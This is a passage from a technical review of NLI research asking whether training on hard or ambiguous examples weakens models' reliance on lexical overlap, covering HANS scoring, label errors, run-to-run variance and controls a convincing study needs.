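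Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, combine these results to argue for basing a new NLI dataset on ambiguous examples. They infer from Gardner and colleagues' comparison that ambiguous examples include under-represented counterexamples. They cite Tu and colleagues' finding that counterexamples take longer to learn as a possible reason why those examples look ambiguous in early epochs. The argument is plausible, but Gardner and colleagues studied single words in SNLI, while Tu and colleagues studied overlap in MultiNLI and did not compute variability.

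### How much selection can change the proportions

The 727 counterexamples with complete overlap make up 0.19% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. Selecting a third of the pairs can at most triple that share, to 0.56%, and only if the selection includes all 727. A random third would contain about 240 of them, and the share would stay at 0.19%.

Counterexamples can make up a larger share of a smaller selection. BERT has only 17,748 forgettable examples, so the 727 counterexamples would make up 4.1% of them if all 727 were forgettable. But the averages in the table above don't show how many are.

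The ratio of counterexamples to supporting examples matters more than the counterexamples' 0.56% share of the training set, because the heuristic applies only to pairs in which all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Removing two-thirds of MultiNLI without touching any of these full-overlap pairs would triple the counterexamples' share, but the heuristic would be right just as often when it applies. Selection makes the heuristic less reliable by removing supporting examples while keeping counterexamples.

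In the counts of McCoy and colleagues, supporting examples outnumber counterexamples by about eight to one. The last three rows below are hypothetical selections that keep all the counterexamples:

| Full-overlap pairs in the training data | Supporting examples | Counterexamples | How often the heuristic is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MultiNLI | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| A random third | 719 | 87 | 89% |
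| A third of the supporting examples | 719 | 261 | 73% |
| 12% of the supporting examples | 259 | 261 | 50% |
| 6% of the supporting examples | 129 | 261 | 33% |

If the three labels are equally common, full overlap gives no information about entailment when the heuristic is right 33% of the time. To reach that point, selection would have to remove 94% of the supporting examples and none of the counterexamples. That is hard to achieve, but a model using the heuristic gets supporting examples right from the start, so many of them should be easy-to-learn.

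If selection removes even more supporting examples, overlap becomes a sign of *non*-entailment. The forgettable examples of the bag-of-words model already show this reversal, with an average overlap of 0.30 for non-entailed pairs and 0.26 for entailed ones. A model trained only on those examples could learn the opposite shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that filtering out one cue can create another.

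The count of 261 is also limited evidence of how a model will behave, because models in the removal experiment appeared to learn from pairs with high but incomplete overlap, which are much more common. The ratio for those pairs could change by a different amount than the ratio for pairs with complete overlap.

### Hard examples that teach the shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that models learn shortcuts mainly from a small number of hard examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer. Hard examples are therefore not always evidence against the shortcut, although the argument so far has treated them that way.

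In their clearest experiment, they trained an image classifier on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ranked the photographs by its errors early in training. They then drew a line through 100 photographs of one class (2% of that class) and trained a new classifier on the altered data. At test time, they drew the same line on every photograph of a second class and counted how many the new classifier assigned to the first.

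When the line was on the 100 easiest photographs, the classifier relied on it at first but then stopped, and made almost none of these mistakes by the end of training. When the line was on the 100 hardest, the classifier misclassified nearly every test photograph in the second class, and its reliance on the line stayed level or grew during the second half of training. The results probably differ because an easy photograph provides enough other evidence to classify it without the line, while in a hard one the line is the most useful evidence available.

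The same pattern appeared with a natural cue. In a set of celebrity portraits where some of the men and none of the women wore glasses, removing a small number of the hardest portraits of men with glasses greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on glasses. Removing up to 97% of the easiest ones did not help.

An equivalent NLI pair would have high overlap and a hypothesis that is entailed but difficult to infer. One HANS pair of this kind has the premise "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" and the hypothesis "The judges shouted". The inference depends on the verb and would fail if "knew" were replaced with "believed". A model that hasn't learned the difference between these verbs can still predict the right label from overlap, so training on the pair could strengthen the heuristic.

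Mulchandani and Kim tested their method on MultiNLI, but the shortcut there was the association between negation words and contradiction, not lexical overlap. They used annotations of which examples contain a negation word to remove the hardest examples from the groups in which that cue points to the right answer. Each group combines a label with the presence or absence of a negation word. Accuracy on the worst group of test pairs rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%.

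Whether this finding counts against selecting hard examples depends on where the harmful examples rank in difficulty. A strong cue lowers the model's error on every example where it points to the right label, including examples that would otherwise be hard. Mulchandani and Kim found that such examples cluster in the easier half of the data. Removing the hardest examples in the whole dataset would therefore mostly remove examples without the cue, and they advise against it when the cue is strong. Selecting the hardest third would instead keep those examples and discard many of the examples from which the model learns the shortcut.

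When the cue is weak, examples that contain it are spread evenly across the difficulty ranking. The hardest third then includes the hard examples that teach the shortcut, so training on that third alone could increase reliance on it. In two image datasets with weak cues, removing a small share of the hardest examples reduced reliance on the shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, report that widely used difficulty scores depend largely on spurious features and fail to capture how hard the relevant features are. If so, the pair about the shouting judges could look easy only because its overlap is high. Selection would then drop it, which would help against the heuristic but also remove an example of how "knew" works.

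It is unclear whether lexical overlap is a strong cue in this sense. Measured by frequency, complete overlap is a weak cue, since it occurs in only 2,158 of roughly 131,000 entailed pairs in MultiNLI (1.6%), compared with the 10% of men who wore glasses in the portrait experiment. But average overlap differs clearly between entailed and other pairs across the whole dataset, and this difference disappears among BERT's forgettable examples, as one would expect if high overlap made entailed pairs easier to learn. Partial overlap therefore looks more like a strong cue. Settling the question for complete overlap would require counting the full-overlap pairs of each label in each region of the map.

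Even a training set with the right proportion of counterexamples may contain unhelpful ones. On two image datasets, Dharmasiri and colleagues built small training sets with equal numbers of typical examples and counterexamples. Choosing the hardest examples within each group worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. They suggest that the examples with the highest difficulty scores are often mislabelled, or too unusual for a model to learn anything general from them.

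They also trained BERT on the 40% of MultiNLI with the largest prediction errors, again with negation words as the shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group was 46.0%, compared with 60.5% for a random 40% and 65.6% for a sample drawn from all difficulty levels.

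## Mislabelled and disputed examples among the hard ones

A mislabelled example can produce the same scores as a valid counterexample to the lexical-overlap heuristic. Suppose two training pairs share the premise "The manager thanked the clerk in the lobby" and the label neutral. The label is right for the hypothesis "The clerk thanked the manager" but wrong for "The manager thanked the clerk", which the premise entails. A model that follows the heuristic predicts entailment for both and might give neutral a probability of 0.05 each time. Both pairs then look hard-to-learn, or ambiguous if the model memorises their labels in later epochs. A model that used word order would separate them, but it would not need training on hard examples to reduce its reliance on the heuristic.

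Any automatic count of counterexamples also includes labelling mistakes. If 2% of the truly entailed full-overlap pairs in MultiNLI had a wrong label, about 44 of the 261 apparent counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues counted would be errors. If 5% did, about 114 of the 261 would be errors, or 44%. Nobody has published the error rate for these pairs. It may be low, since about half of the 261 involve a dropped negation, and most of those are probably genuine counterexamples.

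### Flipping labels on purpose

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether confidence can identify wrong labels. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, choosing only easy-to-learn examples, which were unlikely to be mislabelled already. They then retrained RoBERTa-large and recomputed the scores. Confidence fell sharply for the flipped examples, and variability rose for some of them.

They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell flipped examples from unflipped ones, using equal numbers of each. The classifier reached an F1 score of 100% with confidence as its only input. With variability alone it reached 70%, only slightly better than the 67% it would get by calling every example flipped, which gives 50% precision and 100% recall on a balanced set.

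A similar classifier flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 SNLI examples as mislabelled. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

The 4% is a rough estimate because it amounts to only about two examples. Four percent of the 485,000 unflagged examples is 19,400, while 76% of the 15,000 flagged examples is 11,400, so more of SNLI's problem examples may lie outside the flagged set than inside it. The other 24% of the flagged examples, about 3,600, would be clear and correctly labelled. Some of these could be valid counterexamples, but Swayamdipta and colleagues did not report how many were.

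Flipped labels are also easier to find than real errors. Sweeney (2021), in *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, a thesis at the University of Washington, points out that crowd workers are more likely to make mistakes when a premise is long or ambiguous. A flipped label on an easy example contradicts a confident prediction by the model, while real errors often occur on examples where the model's prediction is uncertain.

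### Deleting suspected errors from MultiNLI

Sweeney therefore looked for natural errors in MultiNLI, using RoBERTa-large with three methods:

- Dataset cartography flagged every pair with a confidence below 0.05 over 12 epochs.
- Cleanlab, a software package, estimated how often one label stands where another belongs. It used predictions from four models, each trained on three-quarters of the data and applied to the remaining quarter.
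- Ensembling trained ten linear classifiers on the fine-tuned model's representations of the pairs. It flagged a pair when most of the classifiers disagreed with its label, counting only predictions from classifiers that had not trained on it.

Each method flagged between 5% and 6.3% of the training pairs. Sweeney relabelled 102 flagged pairs per method by hand, then deleted all the flagged pairs without further inspection and fine-tuned a new model on the rest. For comparison, she also deleted the same number of pairs at random.

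| | Cartography | Cleanlab | Ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 19,636 | 24,687 | 20,684 |
| Mislabelled, in the hand-checked sample | 88% | 55% | 9.8% |
| Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, flagged pairs deleted | 10.8% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| The same, random pairs deleted | 11.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Accuracy on MultiNLI development set, flagged pairs deleted | 75.3% | 35.4% | 75.9% |
| The same, random pairs deleted | 78.3% | 76.0% | 74.5% |

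The model trained on all of MultiNLI got 60.8% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, and accuracy fell steeply after every deletion. One explanation is that the flagged pairs included valid counterexamples that the model needed. Sweeney had expected this because all three methods flag a model's mistakes, which often include counterexamples.

However, deleting random pairs did almost as much damage, so the HANS results are not good evidence for that explanation. The loss of 5% of the data is also an unlikely cause, so something else probably went wrong in the retraining. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the same model on a random third of MultiNLI and still got 89.8% on its matched development set, well above the 75% to 78% that most of Sweeney's retrained models reached.

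Cleanlab was the only method whose deletions did clearly more harm than random ones. A failed training run is a more likely cause than the removal of counterexamples, which Sweeney suggests as a possible cause. The model answered "entailment" for every HANS pair, and its 35.4% on MultiNLI is about what it would score by always giving that answer.

The hand checks are better evidence that some flagged pairs are correctly labelled, though they do not show how many of those are counterexamples. The samples are not comparable across methods, because Sweeney drew the cartography and Cleanlab samples from the 500 most suspect pairs and the ensembling sample from about 14,000 pairs on which all ten classifiers agreed. The 88% figure for cartography therefore applies only to the most suspect pairs on its list. Correct labels are probably much more common further down, since cartography shares 12,086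 of its flagged pairs with ensembling, and about 90% of the ensembling sample was correctly labelled.

### Errors and real disagreement

Checking labels by hand assumes that each pair has one right answer, but pairs often don't. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed.

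Two of their SNLI pairs show the difference between an error and a dispute. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". The original majority chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, so the old label looks like a mistake. In the other, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety with the parachute". The new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, so more labels would not settle the dispute.

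The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, but the share of changed labels could be higher because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the pairs with more agreement. MultiNLI's training labels are probably even less reliable, since each is the label one writer intended, not the majority vote of five people.

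Models tend to fail on pairs that people dispute. Nie and colleagues found that the best models of the time were nearly perfect where human agreement was high and barely better than guessing where it was low. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, found 30 SNLI and MultiNLI problems that every fine-tuned model they tested got wrong, and 66% of these had high label variation. In one, the premise is that two people are signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is that they are signing "their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote, but nothing in the premise shows that the book is their latest, or even a novel.

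In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from defensible readings. They asked four annotators to label 500 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it.

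In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The last two later rejected their own explanations, which left only neutral. Across the 500 pairs, this procedure removed 129 of 878 distinct labels, or 15%. The remaining 749 still average 1.5 per pair, so most of the variation was not error by this standard.

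Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could rank the errors above the valid labels. Methods based on training dynamics, including two versions of data maps, did significantly worse than people and GPT models. GPT-4 was the best automatic method but did worse than people. So confidence makes artificial errors in clear examples easy to find, but it is a poor guide to which labels are wrong when several are plausible.

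Reanalyses of these datasets give little sign that errors or disputes concentrate in the kinds of pairs that contradict the heuristic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) found that lexical overlap did not predict whether a VariErr label departed from the consensus or whether the annotator later rejected it. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of departing from the consensus by nine but lowered the odds that annotators would reject their own labels by about a third. The ninefold increase is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations.

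Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that negation, quantifiers and related structures explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in disagreement across ChaosNLI. This matters because many of the counterexamples in MultiNLI involve negation. Both reanalyses cover only pairs that were already in dispute, and neither isolates pairs with complete overlap.

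### Ambiguous to people or ambiguous to the model

In dataset cartography, an "ambiguous" example is one where the model's confidence in the label varies widely during training, whether or not people disagree about the label. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared this variability with human disagreement on the SNLI development set, where each pair has five human labels. They measured human agreement as how often each annotator matched the majority of the other four. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the training and development sets together to get confidence and variability for the same pairs.

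Human agreement was high on high-confidence pairs and often low on low-confidence ones. Among pairs with similar confidence, variability added little information about agreement. Disagreement between people is therefore linked mainly to low confidence, which defines the hard-to-learn group.

A pair can be ambiguous to people or to a model without being ambiguous to both. Careful readers should agree that "The manager thanked the clerk" does not entail "The clerk thanked the manager", but a model that is slowly learning to use word order may keep changing its prediction. People are evenly split on the parachute pair, but a model could predict entailment in the first epoch and never change its prediction. The pair would then look easy-to-learn if its assigned label were entailment and hard-to-learn if it were neutral.

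The ambiguous group also contains disputed and mislabelled examples. Highly variable examples have middling confidence, so people probably agree on them less than on easy ones. One ambiguous SNLI example has the premise "A mom is feeding two babies" and the hypothesis "A mom is giving her children carrots to eat". Its label is contradiction, but Swayamdipta and colleagues consider it neutral.

### What this means for selection

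High variability is a safer criterion than low confidence when the selection is small. The pairs with the lowest confidence are the most likely to be mislabelled, as Sweeney's sample from the top 500 shows, so a small set of them would consist mostly of errors. Ranking by variability avoids this because low confidence limits variability. A pair with a confidence of 0.05 can have a variability of at most 0.22, so a pair whose wrong label always gets a low probability from the model cannot rank near the top.

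The protection is much weaker with the usual 33% cut, because the hard and ambiguous thirds of MultiNLI are nearly the same. According to Du and colleagues' figures, only about 2.8% of the training pairs, or 11,000, are in the hard third but not the ambiguous third. Sweeney's cartography run flagged 19,636 pairs, all of which would be in the hard third. If the two maps matched, at least 8,600 of the flagged pairs would also be in the ambiguous third. The maps must differ somewhat, since they come from separate training runs, but selecting pairs by variability would probably still include thousands of suspect ones.

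Neither score can distinguish valid counterexamples the model learns late from labelling errors it memorises late. Excluding every pair with very low confidence would remove many errors, but also the valid counterexamples that are hardest for the model.

Training on valid counterexamples encourages a model to use word order or grammar, but training on entailed pairs mislabelled as neutral encourages it to withhold "entailment" even when the inference is sound. Enough of these errors could raise accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS while lowering it on the entailed half. To anyone who checked only the non-entailed half, the model would appear to rely less on the heuristic.

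For full overlap, people could settle the matter by relabelling the pairs. Each VariErr annotator took about 26 hours to label and explain 500 pairs. At that pace, one person would need about 38 hours for all 727 full-overlap counterexamples that Tu and colleagues found in MultiNLI.

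## How reliance on the heuristic is measured

Selecting different training examples weakens the shortcut only if the trained model then treats overlapping pairs differently. This is hard to measure, partly because a good model should use overlap too. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a feature, such as high overlap, relates to a label, such as entailment:

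- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example with both the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an example with neither would take on the label if it gained the feature.

"The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", makes the label neutral. Most changes that reduce the word overlap of an entailed pair also change its label, so even a perfect model's predictions would vary with overlap. But overlap does not guarantee entailment, since "The doctor paid the actor" overlaps with the premise just as much and does not follow from it. A model relies on the heuristic when it predicts entailment from overlap alone. To detect this, a test must hold overlap constant while the label varies, as HANS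 does.

### Reading a HANS score

Let E be a model's accuracy on the entailed half of HANS and N its accuracy on the non-entailed half, both in percent. The model answers "entailment" for E% of the entailed pairs and (100 − N)% of the non-entailed ones. The gap between these two rates measures how well it tells the pairs apart:

gap = E − (100 − N) = E + N − 100

Since the halves are equal in size, overall accuracy is (E + N) / 2, or 50 + gap / 2. It depends only on the gap, and not on how often the model answers "entailment". Five invented models show the difference:

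| Model | Entailed pairs correct | Non-entailed pairs correct | Overall accuracy | Pairs answered "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Answers "entailment" with few exceptions | 100% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Answers "entailment" less readily | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Guesses among three labels | 33% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Never answers "entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

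An overall score of 60% can therefore mean 100% on the entailed half and 20% on the non-entailed half, or 80% and 40%. Both models distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs equally well, but the 80/40 model answers "entailment" less often. It would seem twice as robust if only the non-entailed half were scored.

The overall score can also rise because a model has become less likely to predict entailment on any pair. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 on every entailed HANS pair and 0.7 on every non-entailed one. It predicts entailment every time and scores 50%. If further training moves 0.25 of the probability from entailment to neutral on every pair, the entailment probabilities fall to 0.65 and 0.45. If neutral has most of the remaining probability, the model now gets every pair right, although its entailment probabilities for the two kinds of pair are no further apart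 than before.

The errors that such a shift causes might not appear in HANS at all, because every entailed pair in HANS has complete overlap. A model that uses overlap gives those pairs a high probability of entailment, which can fall a long way before the model's answer changes. Entailed pairs with less overlap probably start with lower probabilities, so the model would get them wrong first. Accuracy on low-overlap entailed pairs from MultiNLI is therefore a useful check alongside HANS.

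### Three labels scored as two

McCoy and colleagues score a model on HANS by taking the most probable of its three labels, then merging neutral with contradiction because the distinction between them was often unclear for their sentence pairs. For example, given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, which would make the label neutral. But the premise also suggests that he did not, which would make it contradiction.

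An alternative is to add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before comparing them with entailment. If a model assigns 0.4 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, the usual rule of taking the most probable label yields "entailment", while the alternative yields "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the rules because their models nearly always gave one label more than half the probability. Training on hard or ambiguous examples could make models less confident, and the choice of rule would then matter more.

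The merger also means that two of the three possible answers count as non-entailment. A model that guesses at random will therefore choose non-entailment more often than entailment, as Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI*. It gets about 67% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with 56.2% for RoBERTa-large after ordinary fine-tuning in Joshi and colleagues' test. So a model that learned nothing from its training data could appear to rely less on the heuristic when tested on that half of HANS.

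Training can also replace the overlap heuristic with a new shortcut. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MultiNLI plus HANS-like examples, holding out some sentence types for testing. BERT then got 0% on entailed passives, such as the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer". BERT models trained on MultiNLI alone almost always get these right. The added examples still included many non-entailed passives, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. This error shows up only in the entailed half of HANS.

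How often a model predicts entailment can also change for reasons other than its use of overlap. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, then corrupted the spelling of 30% of the content words in the hard training examples, which reduced the visible overlap. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 percentage points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, across both models and four kinds of corruption, whereas a model that relied on overlap should have predicted entailment less often. The models seem to tend to predict entailment when they are uncertain, even when overlap is lower. Bhargava and colleagues warn that a model could do well on a test like HANS and still have this tendency.

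### Variation between runs and implementations

Even a correctly scored HANS result can be misleading if it comes from one training run. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained in *BERTs of a feather* differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Although they did about equally well on MultiNLI, their accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Most of the five sentence types varied even more:

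| Non-entailed pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
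| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The average in the fourth row is high partly because the models were less likely to predict entailment when the premise contained "and". They got only 83% of the entailed pairs with such premises right, compared with 98% to 100% for the other entailed lexical-overlap types.

Random variation this large can easily be mistaken for an effect of data selection. If two equally good training methods each have a standard deviation of 12 points and a study runs each three times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(12²/3 + 12²/3), or about 10 points. A 10-point gain would then be weak evidence. About 12 runs per method would reduce the standard error to 5 points, making a 10-point gain about two standard errors. A 5-point gain would need about 46 runs per method to reach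 the same ratio.

HANS scores vary widely between runs even though the test set is large. If a model's successes on the 5,000 non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 0.6 points, but it is about 20 times that. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) attributes most of the variance on test sets like HANS to correlations between examples. A model that handles one subject-object swap probably handles most of them, so thousands of pairs from a few templates provide far fewer independent observations. The paper also finds that scores are unstable throughout training, so the choice of when to stop can change the result.

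HANS scores can differ even more between implementations of the same training procedure. Bhargava and colleagues report that published scores for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%. They got 54.0% over three runs with a widely used library's training program, and averaged 69% over 16 runs with their own. They do not attribute the gain to a change in the model's architecture. Accuracy on MultiNLI was about 84% with both programs.

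A selection method that reached 65% would therefore beat every published BERT-base score in that range but do worse than ordinary fine-tuning with Bhargava and colleagues' program. A fair comparison needs a baseline trained with the same code and settings.

### Unfamiliar syntax as a rival explanation

A low HANS score may reflect something other than the overlap heuristic. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise:

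| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | High-overlap MultiNLI, entailed | High-overlap MultiNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

A model that predicted entailment whenever overlap was high would fail on the non-entailed pairs in both sets. Joshi and colleagues point out that many HANS pairs require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives and adverbs like "probably". A test that changes the label while keeping overlap constant has to change some other feature, and the model may not know how that feature affects the label. A model might therefore mislabel "The senators helped the managers" because it has not learned to handle passives.

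Unfamiliar syntax cannot explain every failure, though. Subject-object swaps use plain active sentences, yet the 100 BERT models averaged only 19% accuracy on them. RoBERTa-large also got 99.9% of the entailed HANS pairs right, whereas a model confused by the syntax, with no preference for any label, should have made mistakes on those too. The two explanations probably work together. When a model cannot work out how a construction affects meaning, it answers "entailment", perhaps because the words match.

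The MultiNLI pairs may make models look more robust than they are. With an 80% threshold, a ten-word hypothesis can contain one word that is absent from the premise, and that word may be "never" or an antonym. A dropped negation can also reveal the label. A model can rely on such cues to label the pair correctly without using word order.

The models do get some natural pairs wrong. All 100 BERT runs misclassified a MultiNLI pair whose premise describes a man leaving his mare Whitebelly behind and borrowing Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis is "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle", and the label is contradiction.

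HANS therefore probably overstates how much the heuristic affects ordinary text, while the high-overlap MultiNLI pairs understate it. Training could also raise a model's HANS score by teaching it passives and other rare constructions, without changing how it handles unfamiliar ones.

### What other tests can show

A second test of overlap that uses different constructions can help show whether a gain on HANS extends beyond that dataset. McCoy and colleagues used an existing set of comparisons in which the hypothesis swaps the things compared, as in "The cat is nastier than the dog" and "The dog is nastier than the cat". The set's vocabulary differs from that of HANS, which contains no comparatives.

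*Contrast sets* are made by slightly editing existing test examples, usually to change the label. How well they test for reliance on word overlap depends on the edit. Suppose the premise is "The manager thanked the clerk in the lobby" and the original hypothesis is "The manager thanked the clerk". Changing the hypothesis to "The clerk thanked the manager" changes the label but not the overlap, so it tests the heuristic. Changing "thanked" to "scolded" changes both the label and the overlap, so a model that relies on overlap might still get it right. If a model earns credit only for getting both the original and edited versions right, one that always answers "entailment" scores 0% instead of 50%.

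NLI Diagnostics and AdversarialNLI do not isolate the overlap heuristic, so a gain on either supports only the claim that out-of-distribution accuracy improved. Breaking down NLI Diagnostics results by linguistic phenomenon can at least show which kinds of inference improved.

A test named for word overlap may also measure something different from HANS. McCoy and colleagues explain that one well-known stress test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the overlap without changing the label. The test therefore measures whether a model wrongly treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. A model could pass it and still predict entailment for every full-overlap pair.

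MERGE, by contrast, leaves the shortcuts intact. Zgreabăn and colleagues replace a word that occurs in both sentences with the same new word in each, which preserves the overlap, the syntax and the label. A model can therefore still rely on overlap, and a good score is no evidence against the heuristic. The models were inconsistent even though the shortcuts still worked. Their accuracy on individual variants was close to their accuracy on the originals, but accuracy fell markedly when an original counted as correct only if the model also got most of its variants right. Some failures on new test data therefore have causes other than a shortcut that no longer works.

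### Test sets chosen by difficulty

The other approach is to sort an existing dataset automatically. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, build *bias-amplified splits*, in which the training set contains only examples that seem to fit common patterns and the test set contains only those that seem to go against them. They identify the exceptions in three ways:

- Dataset cartography selects the examples with the lowest confidence.
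- A hypothesis-only model selects the examples on which its own confidence is lowest.
- Clustering groups examples that a fine-tuned model represents similarly, then selects those whose label differs from the most common one in their group.

For MultiNLI, each method leaves 79% of the training data. Reif and Schwartz also trained on a random 79% and averaged three runs of RoBERTa-large for each condition. With clustering, the results were:

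| Training data | Exceptions in the MultiNLI validation set | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MultiNLI | 71.9% | 99.8% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 71.9% | 99.8% | 55.7% |
| The 79% without exceptions | 50.5% | 99.8% | 2.9% |

Removing the exceptions almost eliminated correct answers on non-entailed HANS pairs, while removing the same number of random examples had little effect. This is strong evidence that RoBERTa-large learns how to classify those pairs from the exceptions. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set barely reflected the change, falling by only about two points on average across all three methods.

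Selecting ambiguous examples does little if the dataset lacks exceptions to the heuristic. Training on the most ambiguous third of the data without exceptions raised accuracy on exceptions in the validation set only from 50.5% to 51.4%, while restoring 20% of the exceptions recovered about half the lost accuracy.

Not all of the exceptions involve overlap. RoBERTa-large trained on all of MultiNLI got only 51.4% of the entailed exceptions right, compared with 99.8% of the entailed HANS pairs. Many of those exceptions may be pairs with few shared words. These splits can therefore measure dependence on common patterns in general, but it takes a separate test, such as HANS, to show whether overlap is one of those patterns.

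Cosma and colleagues instead sort the test set into easy, ambiguous and hard pairs, using scores from models trained on the test set itself. They use those models only for sorting and evaluate a separate model, trained on the normal training data. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa got 94.7% of the easy pairs right, 75.8% of the ambiguous ones and 53.8% of the hard ones.

Word overlap differed between labels in the easy group, but not significantly in the hard group. With only 1,014 hard MultiNLI pairs, the test could have missed a small difference. Cosma and colleagues describe the harder groups as having little word overlap, so those groups probably contain few of the full-overlap pairs that HANS tests.

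Which examples count as hard depends on the model used to choose them. DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 11 points (64.6% against 53.8%) on the hard MultiNLI pairs chosen with RoBERTa, but by only one point (75.9% against 75.0%) on those chosen with DeBERTa. Cosma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty levels carry over between models, but on SNLI both models did better on the ambiguous group chosen with DeBERTa than on the easy one.

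A more serious problem arises when the same scores select both the training and the test data. If a study trains and tests on low-confidence pairs, the test set resembles the selected training set more than it resembles the full dataset. The test is then closer to in-distribution for the model trained on selected data, so a gain may come from learning what hard pairs have in common rather than from relying less on the heuristic.

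Cosma and colleagues found more neutral pairs in their hard groups. If half of all hard pairs were neutral, a model could gain accuracy on them just by answering "neutral" when unsure. It could also gain accuracy by reproducing annotators' mistakes, since low-confidence test pairs are more likely to be mislabelled. Cosma and colleagues say their method cannot identify mislabelled pairs.

Both groups also tested models on examples that they had not selected with their difficulty scores. Reif and Schwartz used HANS, and Cosma and colleagues used an existing stress test to evaluate models trained on the data they had selected.

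### Controls for a convincing study

To show that training on hard or ambiguous examples reduces reliance on overlap, a study needs at least five controls:

- It should compare the selected examples with a random subset of equal size, because using less data may itself change the HANS score. Matching the proportions of the three labels would also rule out a simple shift towards "neutral".
- It should give each model the same number of training steps. With 32 examples per step, three epochs on MultiNLI take about 36,800 steps, but three epochs on a third of it take only 12,300. Bhargava and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores while barely changing the MultiNLI accuracy of larger models, so ordinary validation would not reveal the difference. Nine epochs on the third would equalise the steps, and the random third should get nine epochs too, so that both models see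 each example equally often.
- It should use many seeds and report the spread as well as the average. Some of the repetitions should include the run that scores the examples, since the selected set also varies by chance.
- It should report both halves of HANS, preferably for each sentence type, so that readers can distinguish better use of syntax from a general reluctance to predict entailment.
- It should not use HANS or any other OOD test set to choose settings, seeds or stopping points. If ten equally good runs follow a bell curve with the BERT average of 28% and standard deviation of 12 points, the best of them will score about 46% on average. Reporting that run would create an apparent gain of 18 points from chance alone.

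## Training only on the hard or ambiguous examples

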